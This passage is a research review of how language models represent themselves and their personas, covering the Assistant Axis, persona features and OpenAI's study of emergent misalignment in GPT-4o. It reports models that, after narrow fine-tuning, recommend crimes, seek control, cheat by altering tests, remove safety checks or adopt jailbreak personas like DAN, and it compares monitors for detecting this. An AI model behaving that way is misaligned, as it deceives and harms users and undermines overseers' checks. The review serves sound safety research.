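A model can describe itself correctly without recognising its own text. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code. Asked "Who are you?" 100 times, it still mostly named GPT or OpenAI. But its accuracy at identifying which of two summaries was its own rather than Claude's fell close to chance (50%). The two abilities weren't fully separate, since its self-descriptions also became unstable when it had to answer as a Python string, and most of the other fine-tuned models in the study lost both.

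None of the tests of turn ownership or self-recognition measures how a model describes itself. Latent 2138 in Gemma 2 2B, which responds to personal questions, is more closely related to self-description, as are features that make a character call itself an AI.

These experiments also don't measure experience. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) shows that models can fail to report even their internal states. The researchers injected representations of pain and other emotions into several models' activations. A classifier could use the activations to tell injected pain from injected sadness 98% to 100% of the time, but the models almost never reported the injected state. The one exception was Llama, which named the state in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of the same 120 for a report based on text alone. A pain representation is not evidence that a model feels pain, and a correct report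 would not be either, since a model can learn to report an internal variable without feeling anything.

### What a comparison of features would add

None of these studies uses crosscoders. The eight directions that Li and colleagues edit describe how two roles differ inside one chat model, and they may mix the role name, the reasoning block and the end of the turn. A crosscoder trained on that model and its base model could represent these three features with separate latents. Latent Scaling could then test whether each latent is absent from the base model's activations.

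A crosscoder might still miss the self-index. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant's message and the others is about as large in the last third of the message as in the first, so a latent for the self-index would need to be active at nearly every token of every assistant message. Sparse training discourages such latents, so much of the self-index could end up in the reconstruction error. As with Gemma 2 2B, the base model's unfamiliarity with the template would also complicate the comparison.

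Gemma 2 2B, the subject of most crosscoder work so far, is a poor candidate for studying self-recognition because G. and Lindsey found essentially no entropy effect in models of about that size, including Gemma. OLMo 3 32B looks better because it shows the effect and has a public checkpoint for each stage of training. If latents specific to the assistant's turn appeared at supervised fine-tuning, then became active on the model's own text outside that turn after preference optimisation, that would suggest that preference optimisation reused latents formed during fine-tuning.

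## What makes up the assistant persona and how much of it the base model already has

The self-index marks which turn is the assistant's, but not what sort of character speaks in it. A chat model can answer as its default persona (the Assistant), play a role or write a story about someone else. Comparing which features are active in each situation may reveal what the Assistant consists of. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in Gemma 3 4B, a chat model with 34 layers.

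### Features that bring the Assistant back

They used sparse autoencoders from the public Gemma Scope 2 collection, with about 65,000 latents at each of layers 9, 17 and 22. The model answered 7,500 emotional messages as the Assistant and 7,500 similar ones in each of four roles: Jamy, a janitor in a CD shop; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and a dog named Poppy. It also began 5,000 stories in which a character expresses an emotion.

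The researchers collected features at the five template tokens between the user's message and the reply, at "you" in the message, and at "I" in the reply. They kept features that were active in a large share of the samples and differed between situations. Features at the template tokens also had to stay active when the instruction was reworded, as a feature for playing a role should when "You are" becomes "Respond as".

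They then steered the model with each remaining feature, in both directions, at twice the feature's highest activation in the dataset. If a feature peaks at 50, positive steering adds 100 times its direction. For each feature, the model produced 72 texts from 12 prompts, which asked about the model itself, asked about roles or requested stories. A second language model, acting as judge, compared these with unsteered texts and described the change. People checked 191 of the texts and confirmed the effect in 90% of those where the judge had found one.

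Between 108 and 225 features per layer had a consistent effect. Nearly half of them changed the tone, the subject matter or the literary quality of the text. Most of the others affected its structure, such as the paragraphing, or had no single clear effect across the prompts. Only 15 made the text more like the Assistant's:

| Effect of positive steering | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
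| Brings the Assistant back as the speaker | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes a character's nature towards an AI | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives a character the Assistant's traits | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Steering with the features that restore the Assistant persona makes the model stop role-playing. One test prompt tells the model that it is Lyra, an elven archivist, and asks about her work. When steered with feature 17452, the model discusses how to portray Lyra instead of speaking as her. Three of the four features could restore the Assistant even after a character had replied once, but only if the steering covered at least part of a later user message. The model may therefore select a persona while processing the user's message.

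With the features for an AI's nature, the character keeps speaking but its identity changes. At layer 9, feature 2575 makes characters describe themselves as an AI or a language model. At layer 22, the only feature of this kind, 794, represents being Gemma, a language model made by Google. In Gemma 2 2B, the model's correct name also depended on later layers than its general chatbot behaviour did, though one feature in another model adds only a little support for this pattern.

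The trait features have the mildest effect. They leave Lyra an archivist but make her ask whether the user has any questions. The four trait features at layer 17 cover comforting the user, inviting questions, mentioning a request and reassuring the user that help is available.

The features at layer 9 mostly concern who speaks and in what form, those at layer 17 concern manner, and the two at layer 22 are narrow concepts. Similarly, the number of features that add a subject, such as teaching or heavy machinery, rises from 2 at layer 9 to 24 at layer 17 and 42 at layer 22, as the roles become more distinct.

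Fifteen is a small number of features, and other thresholds or another dictionary would change the counts. Danilov and colleagues also steered with 50 random directions per layer at comparable strengths, and none brought back the Assistant or its traits, so the effects do not come from steering strength alone. The test does not show whether the model needs any one of these features. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was linked to, probably because other features carry the same information.

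### Why a role keeps part of the Assistant

Several of these features stay active when the model plays a role, and nearly all of them disappear in stories. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each is active:

| Feature | Assistant | Janitor | Teacher | Robot | Dog | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2575, being an AI (layer 9) | 94.9 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 98.9 | 47.0 | 21.1 |
| 143, comforting the user (layer 17) | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
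| 972, inviting questions (layer 17) | 85.1 | 89.9 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| 2439, offering reassurance (layer 17) | 85.4 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 69.3 | 14.2 | 0.1 |
| 794, being Gemma (layer 22) | 86.2 | 11.0 | 22.2 | 67.7 | 28.4 | 0.0 |

Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role adds its own content to a core of the Assistant's traits and identity, rather than replacing the Assistant. Story characters lack this core. How much of it remains varies a lot between roles. The robot role keeps most of it, while the dog role keeps little apart from comforting the user.

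The contrast probably arises because the model still has a user to answer when it plays a role. In a story, the model describes one character to a reader, and the Assistant has nobody to comfort or invite questions from. This also makes the trait features weaker evidence for a core that belongs to the Assistant. Every message in the role condition was emotional, and a kind human janitor would also comfort an upset customer. A story in which one character comforts another would be a fairer comparison.

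The identity features are harder to explain away. Feature 2575, which represents being an AI, was active in 74% of the janitor's samples, even though nothing about being a janitor calls for it. It was also active in 21% of stories, so it doesn't completely separate the janitor from story characters. Steering with the AI-nature features at layers 17 and 22 also changed story characters.

Roles and stories share a state that Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode. Feature 133 at layer 9, one of the clearest signs of this state, was active in 4% of the Assistant's samples, 45% of the teacher's, at least 97% of each other role's, and every story. Subtracting the feature flattens a character and often makes a story open with a preamble from the Assistant. Strong emotion can activate it even when the prompt doesn't assign a role. When the user expressed stress, it was active in up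 to 23% of the Assistant's samples, and some of those replies contained theatrical language or stage directions.

The researchers repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B with dictionaries from a different team. The identity and trait features were active, on average, in 74% of samples from the Assistant and 56% of those from the roles, and in at most 0.1% of those from the stories. So the pattern isn't limited to Gemma or to one set of dictionaries. But both models are chat models, so the study can't show which of these features post-training created.

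### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) made a coarser measurement that they could also apply to base models. They looked for a single direction that separates the Assistant from other characters in three chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with 275 roles, from consultant and debugger to ghost and whale. For each role, they wrote five system prompts and combined them with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question was how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. A language model classified each answer as fully playing the role, partly playing it while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of the answers that qualified to get role vectors. For the default Assistant, they collected 1,200 answers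 to the same questions with neutral system prompts or none.

If $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the Assistant's average and $\mathbf{r}_1,\dots,\mathbf{r}_K$ are the vectors for fully played roles, the Assistant Axis is

$$\mathbf{v}=\bar{\mathbf{a}}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{r}_k.$$

The subtraction removes what all the answers have in common. Suppose an activation had just two numbers, one for the topic and one for the kind of speaker. If the Assistant's average is $(10, 3)$ and the roles' average is $(10, -1)$, the difference is $(0, 4)$. The topic cancels because the Assistant and the roles answered the same questions, leaving only the difference between speakers.

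Lu and colleagues arrived at this definition after a search that didn't assume an Assistant direction. They applied principal component analysis to the role vectors. The first principal component is the direction along which these vectors vary most, that is, the unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ that maximises

$$\sum_k\big(\mathbf{u}\cdot(\mathbf{r}_k-\bar{\mathbf{r}})\big)^2,$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$ is the average role vector. At one end were roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant, and at the other were bards, ghosts and tricksters. The ordering was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

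The default Assistant's position on this component was 3% of the range away from the consultants' end. On the next nine components, it was well inside the range. The first component and the Assistant Axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer. A similarity of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the two directions are closely related but not interchangeable.

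Part of the agreement may come from the method. The component analysis also included separate vectors for answers that partly played a role but still mentioned being an AI, so some of the variation it found may reflect whether an answer mentions being an AI. The first component also depends on which roles are on the list, and it may not concern the Assistant. In Llama 3.1 70B it failed to separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, which is why Lu and colleagues recommend the simple difference of averages.

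Steering confirmed that the axis affects the identity the model claims. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally said Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose, similar to the immersed replies Danilov and colleagues found in Gemma 3 4B.

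A model can also move along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, coding and writing mostly kept the models near the Assistant's end, while therapy-like exchanges and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away. To counter this, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which raises any activation below a set minimum along the axis to that minimum. Capping activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful answers to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the overall scores on four tests of ability.

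### Steering base models with the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis exists before post-training by extracting it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and using it to steer the base models. Base models don't reliably answer questions about themselves, so they gave the models sentence openings to complete. Three were about the speaker's purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to" and "I exist to") and two were about the speaker's character ("I would describe myself as" and "People would say I am").

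For each opening and steering strength, the base model wrote 400 continuations of up to 512 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised them, and the researchers chose categories. Claude then gave each statement of purpose one label, such as mental health, coaching or religion, and each self-description up to three, such as agreeableness or openness.

Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers in supportive and professional work, such as therapists and consultants. In both models, fewer speakers described a religious or spiritual purpose. The self-descriptions more often included traits such as friendly, kind and helpful. Other changes differed between the models. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's mentioned creativity and curiosity less.

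Lu and colleagues infer that the axis mainly draws on helpful, harmless human characters that the base model can already represent, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI. The first claim is well supported, because a direction from the chat model has a related and coherent effect in a model that has never had chat training, which would be surprising if post-training had created that direction. However, they report no comparison with random directions, so it is hard to say how much of the shift towards ordinary professions is specific to the axis.

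The evidence about AI is weaker. None of the categories was for machines, which suggests that few continuations described one, but an opening like "People would say I am" makes a human speaker more likely. Base models do already have a concept of an AI assistant. The base version of Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for dialogues with a smartphone assistant, and Gemma 2 2B with half of its base layers replaced called itself ChatGPT. Post-training seems to have tied this concept to the direction for a helpful professional.

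A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Lu and colleagues took the answers that the chat version of Gemma 2 27B had written in its various roles, ran them through the base version, and repeated the component analysis. The first three components matched the chat model's, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Because both models processed the same text, this shows that the base model distinguishes the characters in much the same way when processing their answers, but not that it would write as any of them.

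The axis seems to be a direction that the base model already had and that post-training put to a new use. The chat model starts near one end by default, whereas a base model's position depends on the text it is continuing. But the axis is an average over many differences between speakers, so it may combine old features for helpfulness with newer ones for being Gemma or Qwen, and a single direction can't separate them.

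### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general account that fits these findings. A model learns to simulate many of the writers and characters in its pre-training text in order to predict that text. Post-training then elicits one character, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, the user of a chat model is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

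The account is meant to explain behaviour that developers didn't ask for. Anthropic's shorter introduction, *The persona selection model*, mentions that Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Nobody would train an AI to promise this, but it is an ordinary thing for a helpful human character to say.

The account also has consequences for fine-tuning. According to *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study from the research group Truthful AI, it implies that new training examples serve as evidence about who the Assistant is, and that the model moves towards the character who best explains them. After fine-tuning on archaic bird names, for example, models began to behave like someone from the nineteenth century. Jan Betley and colleagues have described the process in Bayesian terms. For two candidate characters and training examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the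 odds change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(\text{careful}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{careful})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{malicious})}{P(x_i\mid\text{careful})}.$$

Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of a careful programmer, and each piece of insecure code is twice as likely to come from a malicious one. Ten pieces multiply the odds of a malicious programmer by $2^{10}=1{,}024$, which makes the malicious programmer about ten times as likely as the careful one. (These numbers are made up, and training doesn't literally do this calculation.) The model then picks up the malicious programmer's other traits along with the insecure coding. If the code is for a security course, a careful teacher would write it too, so each piece multiplies the odds by a number close to 1 and little should change, which matches what happened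 with GPT-4o.

In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues write that they are unsure how completely their theory explains assistants' behaviour, and that its dependence on a model's size and training needs study.

### Stories about people who resemble the Assistant

*Story Imprinting* is a useful test because its training data seem to contain no evidence about who the Assistant is. It fine-tuned chat models on short stories with only human characters, then checked whether the Assistant took on the characters' traits in ordinary conversation. In most of the experiments, each training example was a request for a story, with the story as the model's reply.

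One set of 6,000 stories was about people who give advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is helpful until the other person turns insulting, then slips harmful suggestions into friendly advice. After training on this set, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. The test topics were new, so the model hadn't simply memorised the bad advice.

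Preferences carried over as well, even when no character stated them. In another set of stories, the narration hints through body language that an adviser dislikes spreadsheets, though the advice is good. When Kimi K2.6, an open-weight chat model, had to choose between working on a spreadsheet and giving emotional support, it chose the spreadsheet 36% of the time before training on any stories and 43% after training on neutral ones. It chose the spreadsheet 16% of the time after stories with advisers who dislike spreadsheets, and 66% after stories with advisers who like them.

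The researchers then tested which characters the Assistant copies. They trained a model on a mix of 4,000 stories about helpful people and 4,000 about dismissive people. In the stories, when someone tells them not to do something, the helpful people start talking about bees and the dismissive people about crows. A second dataset swapped the animals in case one was easier to learn. The Assistant picked up the helpful people's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive people's in about 10%. A system prompt that made the Assistant dismissive reversed this preference. A base model trained on the same stories mostly followed the same pattern after example dialogues put it into a helpful or dismissive character.

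The Assistant adopted habits more often from advisers with ties to prestigious universities, even when the only sign of the tie was a sweatshirt. In stories that differed only in the name of the adviser's university, the rate was 49.6% for places like Yale or MIT and 21.7% for less prestigious universities. Post-training never taught the Assistant that it had been to university, so it may resemble such people only incidentally, because it is an expert on many subjects.

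These results support part of the persona selection model. If the Assistant were unrelated to the human characters in a model's training text, we would have little reason to expect it to copy helpful people more than dismissive ones. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs carried over to the Assistant no better than stories about humans. This fits the results of Lu and colleagues, who steered base models along the Assistant's direction and got helpful human characters.

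The researchers still think their findings complicate the model. A story about Alex and John isn't direct evidence of the Assistant's character, and pre-training probably contains no coherent character who talks about bees whenever someone says "don't". The stories in the training examples might reveal something about the Assistant because it wrote them, and an author who keeps writing about bees may like bees. But the Assistant also wrote the dismissive people's stories, and it copied them far less.

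They suggest a simpler mechanism, in which the model doesn't have to infer which character it is. During fine-tuning, the model learns to talk about bees when it is in a certain internal state, such as the one after a helpful person hears "don't". When a user says "don't" to the Assistant, the model's state is similar enough to produce the same continuation. The more the Assistant resembles that person, the more similar the states are and the more often the habit carries over.

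How far this applies to ordinary pre-training is uncertain. The habits carried over much more weakly when the stories for the base model were diluted with text like that used in pre-training.

### Evidence that would count against the persona selection model

The claim that pre-training supplies the Assistant's character would be refuted if the Assistant's traits depended mostly on latents that are absent from the base model. So far there are a few candidates for such latents, including Gemma 2 2B's latent for questions beyond the model's knowledge. A few don't refute the claim, because it allows post-training to refine the character.

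Developers could run a more decisive but expensive experiment by removing most portrayals of helpful professionals and AI assistants from the pre-training text, training a new base model and then applying the usual post-training. If the Assistant draws on those characters, it should differ in traits that post-training never addressed, such as its hobbies or the jobs it claims to admire. If it didn't change, that would be strong evidence against the account.

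Researchers can more easily test whether traits arrive together, as they would if fine-tuning selected a whole character. The sabotage stories may still fit that idea, because someone who is kind to polite people and spiteful when insulted is a recognisable human type, and the model may have moved towards it. The bee habit is a better counterexample because it has no natural connection to being helpful, yet the Assistant acquired it while keeping its usual behaviour and its identity as an AI.

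Defenders of the account can call the habit a refinement, but the account rules nothing out if any new behaviour counts as refinement. The explanation in terms of similar internal states has the opposite weakness, since it easily explains the bees but gives much less reason to expect that a model trained on insecure code will start to praise dictators.

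## Misaligned persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied why a model trained to write insecure code also starts to recommend crimes. They released the study in June 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after this training and used steering to test which features affect its behaviour.

### The training data and the test

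To check that the effect wasn't limited to code, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each question it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong one. In one example, the user gets nosebleeds after using a sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends a daily aspirin beforehand, which would make the bleeding worse. For code, GPT-4o wrote secure and insecure answers to the 6,000 programming requests that Betley and colleagues had used.

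The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on these datasets. Each run used 6,000 examples in batches of 64, or about 94 updates. All the datasets with wrong answers or insecure code made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct ones did. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Insecure code caused less than either, which Wang and colleagues attributed to how they generated the data and to the code-trained models' tendency to answer with code.

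Fine-tuning made a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests, about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. The helpful-only model already had a misalignment score of 7% before the fine-tuning, but its bad answers were confined to a few narrow areas.

The misalignment score comes from 44 prompts that Betley and colleagues wrote. Ten are about health, seven are requests for unethical advice, seven are requests for the model's opinions or preferences, six are about dangerous activities and five are invitations to seek power. The other nine are messages from vulnerable users, questions about humans and open-ended remarks such as "hey I feel bored". GPT-4o grades the answers. It first discards refusals and answers that are incoherent, off-topic or absurd, and the model being tested answers those prompts again. GPT-4o then rates the remaining answers from 1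 to 5 for malice, and the score is the percentage rated 4 or 5. Wang and colleagues also read a sample of the high-scoring answers from each model they call misaligned.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of prompts. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models within this study, but they aren't comparable with the 20% and 6% that Betley and colleagues measured under a looser rubric. An absurd answer doesn't count as misaligned unless it is also harmful, which matters because several of the features Wang and colleagues found concern sarcasm.

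### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The SAE covers the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model and was trained on 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. Wang and colleagues ranked its 2.1 million latents by how much their mean activation rose after fine-tuning, averaged over nine misaligned models. Eight of these models were fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. Latents are numbered by this ranking, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

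The researchers then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents, at every token and with a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation at that layer. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75. For each latent, they used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. The ten with the strongest effect were:

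| Latent | Text where it is most active | Rank on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | 58 |
| #89, sarcastic advice | Satirical advice to do something unethical or reckless | 73 |
| #31, sarcasm and satire | Reports of what someone said sarcastically | 45 |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic dialogue | 47 |
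| #340, "what not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense | 795 |
| #274, conflict in fiction | Fan fiction about popular series | Below 1,000 |
| #401, narration | Fiction and other narrative in mixed genres | 573 |
| #249, understatement | Fiction that plays down something serious | 322 |
| #269, scathing review | Mocking reviews of entertainment and experiences | 316 |
| #573, first-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue in the first person | Below 1,000 |

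None of the nine latents with the largest increases made the final list, so a large increase is weak evidence that a latent causes misalignment. The selection relied mostly on steering, which favours directions that can produce misalignment alone and would miss one that matters only in combination with others. The search also left out latents that became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later linked some of these to the assistant persona.

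For the last column, Wang and colleagues ranked the latents on 100 examples from each of the nine training datasets instead of on the test prompts. The toxic latent and the three main sarcasm latents all stayed in the top 100. A researcher who had the training data but didn't yet know how the model misbehaved could therefore have found them by reading through a fairly short list.

### Latent #10, the toxic persona

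In ordinary web text, latent #10 is most active on quotations from people the context shows to be morally dubious. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the study, gives three examples: German airmen in the Second World War laughing about firing on a crowd in a market square, a schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction planning to trap Harry into marriage, and a man boasting that his method for seducing women never fails.

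The latent often peaks on unremarkable words in these passages rather than the most offensive ones. Wang and colleagues compare it to the "context" features in earlier research, which carry information about a long stretch of text. This pattern is consistent with a feature that represents the kind of person speaking, but also with one that represents a hostile tone.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a chat model's refusals, help separate these readings. Some tell the model to play a character without rules, while others ask for the same harmful material under a pretext such as historical research. Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreaks and 15,000 ordinary instructions, then had another model, o3-mini, identify the persona jailbreaks, those that describe a transgressive character in detail. Latent #10 has a higher peak activation on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak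 than on a randomly chosen ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and higher than on a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time.

The second figure is more informative, since both kinds of jailbreak are meant to elicit forbidden answers. But a detailed character description probably makes a prompt longer, and a longer prompt gives the latent more chances to reach a high peak. Persona jailbreaks may also use cruder language. Comparing prompts of equal length and similar tone would give stronger evidence that the latent represents a character.

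When the researchers added latent #10's direction to the original GPT-4o, it answered like a cartoon villain. When offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the direction made the misaligned models less misaligned. According to OpenAI, this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI cautions that steering is imprecise, because answers sometimes become incoherent or stop abruptly at the strengths that produce misalignment.

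The other candidates serve as a rough control for the positive steering. All 1,000 had become more active after fine-tuning and were steered at the same strength in the initial test, so the distinctive effect of latent #10 is not merely a result of disturbing the model. The negative steering is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues subtracted as much of the direction as the limit on incoherence allowed, which may have pushed the activations well below their level in the original GPT-4o. Returning the latent to exactly that level would show more directly how much of the misalignment depends on its increase.

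### The sarcasm latents and the training datasets

Three of the latents suggest a sarcastic character. Latent #89 is most active on long passages of deliberately bad advice, such as a mock guide for executives who want a hostile workplace. Latent #31 responds to descriptions of someone's sarcasm, and latent #55 to sarcastic remarks in stories. In conversations with chatbots, all three are most active when a user tells the model to be sarcastic or when the model answers sarcastically. Their directions are more similar to each other than those of random latents, but not identical.

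The obviously wrong answers are often so extreme that they read like satire, for example when they tell people never to see a doctor. In web text, advice like this probably comes from humorists more often than from people who want to hurt their readers, which may explain why bad medical advice strengthens a feature for sarcasm. Eight of the nine models used for the ranking were trained on such answers, so sarcasm may be overrepresented among the ten latents. However, the researchers report that the most relevant latents come out consistently even when the ranking uses a single misaligned model.

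To see whether different training data produced different kinds of misalignment, Wang and colleagues tested the models on a wider set of 179 prompts:

| Training data | Latents that stand out | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously wrong advice | #31 and #55, two of the sarcasm latents | More recommendations of illegal acts and more absurd answers than after subtly wrong advice |
| Subtly wrong advice | #249, understatement | Fewer recommendations of illegal acts and fewer absurd answers |
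| Insecure code | A pattern unlike either kind of advice | Less misaligned in every category, but more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy |

Some of these differences match the effects of steering. Latent #55 has the strongest influence on how often the model gives absurd answers, and it is much more active after training on obviously wrong advice. The understatement latent also fits subtly wrong advice, which often presents a serious problem as harmless. But the comparison of latent #55 with absurd answers used only one training run per dataset, so it doesn't measure how much the pattern varies between runs.

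Steering GPT-4o with latent #10 makes it recommend more illegal acts but doesn't make it state more falsehoods, whereas steering with latent #31 does make it state more falsehoods. No single latent reproduces the full range of behaviour of any fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned models therefore seem to combine several tendencies, in proportions that depend on the training data, rather than adopt a single evil character.

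Wang and colleagues describe only four of the ten latents as personas. The others concern genres, tones or ways of narrating, and it is less clear why they affect misalignment. Fictional characters say and do things that an assistant would not, so a feature for narration may simply make the model less restrained than usual.

### Detecting misalignment early

In the main comparison, the change in latent #10 alone separates the misaligned fine-tuned models from the aligned ones without error. A single test prompt is enough to classify a model accurately, although prompts that tend to bring out misalignment work better than ordinary instructions. The latent separates these models so well partly because several of them were used to select it from 2.1 million others.

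A harder test used datasets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect answers. The models became measurably misaligned when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong or when 75% of the code was insecure. Latent #10 was already substantially more active at 5% bad data, where the misalignment score was still zero. The health result is especially useful because the original ranking did not use subtly wrong advice.

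Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give some reason to treat an increase at 5% as an early warning rather than a false alarm. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked it eight standard questions. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned. But after training with only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when a system prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string. Models trained with 5% insecure code also showed some misalignment under this prompt.

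A score of zero can therefore mean that the test lacks the right cue. Perhaps latent #10 rises because the model has learned to misbehave in situations that the 44 prompts don't cover. But Dubiński and colleagues did not measure this latent, and they diluted the insecure code with ordinary conversations instead of secure code. Measuring latent #10 in their models, with and without the Python prompt, would test this explanation.

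Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to cheat by fine-tuning it on 6,000 programming answers that passed automatic tests by altering the tests, skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. The model scored 0% for misalignment, but latent #10 was more active than in a model trained on honest answers. In other tests, the cheating model was more deceptive. It more often gave confident answers that would have required tools it didn't have, and it was more willing to remove safety checks to make a system faster.

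The toxic persona latent (#10) doesn't seem to explain all of this behaviour. Steering with it made GPT-4o more likely to remove safety checks and invent impossible facts, but no more likely to give answers that required tools it didn't have. Steering with a different latent, which is most active when one character lies to another, did increase those answers. The toxic persona latent may therefore be useful as a warning even when another feature is responsible for the behaviour.

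Monitoring only latent #10 can also miss misalignment. Fine-tuning on some human-written datasets, including harmless ones, produced misaligned answers along with many incoherent ones, but latent #10 was barely active. When the researchers excluded models with too many incoherent answers, the misalignment score was below 1% for the safety-trained model. They think this is probably a different phenomenon.

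Results from other models suggest that an SAE alone does not reliably detect misalignment. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested several detection methods on 468 model checkpoints, 217 of which were dangerous. The SAE-based monitors missed between 31.8% and 41.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. A simpler measure, based on the main direction of change among a set of traits, missed 18.9%. The SAE monitors did not use latents chosen by steering, so the result is stronger evidence about SAEs as general detectors than about latent #10.

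### Personas in the reasoning of o3-mini

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model imitates written answers, so it might pick up a malicious character from their wording. This is less likely in reinforcement learning because the model writes its own answers and receives only a score. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, and rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance. The model failed to learn the task in the health run, but several other runs produced broad misalignment, especially in a helpful-only version of the model.

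The original o3-mini often states that it is ChatGPT in the reasoning it writes before answering. After training that rewards bad answers, it sometimes names another character instead, such as "AntiGPT", a "bad boy persona" or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character from a well-known jailbreak. In an automatic count, models rewarded for wrong advice mentioned such characters on substantially more prompts than the original model or models rewarded for correct advice.

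The graders rewarded bad code and inaccurate advice rather than any particular character, so the model must have drawn on characters it had already learned. This fits the persona explanation well. But written reasoning isn't a complete record of what happens inside a model, and a model may mention a persona after other changes have made a harmful answer likely. The SAE was built for GPT-4o, so these examples also can't show that o3-mini uses a counterpart of latent #10.

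### Re-alignment with correct examples

Fine-tuning can remove misalignment about as easily as it causes it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI started with a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and had a misalignment score of 17.7%. They report that further training on secure code, in batches of four, lowered the score to 0% after 30 updates, or 120 examples. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5% after 35 updates.

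In the broader tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 updates. The model re-aligned with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one re-aligned with secure code, and its latent #10 activity fell but did not return to normal. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in an unrelated field may mainly suppress the broad misalignment, while training in the original field does more to reverse what the model learned.

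Dubiński and colleagues found that a little misalignment remained even after much longer re-alignment. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Its answers to the standard questions were almost all aligned, but with the Python prompt about 0.4% were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate without it. This is a large improvement for most purposes, but it shows that 120 good examples shouldn't be expected to remove every effect of the bad ones.

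The speed of re-alignment may also depend on superficial properties of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to re-align the model, which then resisted becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid re-alignment disappeared, and the re-aligned model could become misaligned again. Their model and data differ from OpenAI's, so this doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but it would be worth repeating the GPT-4o experiment with answers of equal length.

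### From an amplified persona to broad misalignment

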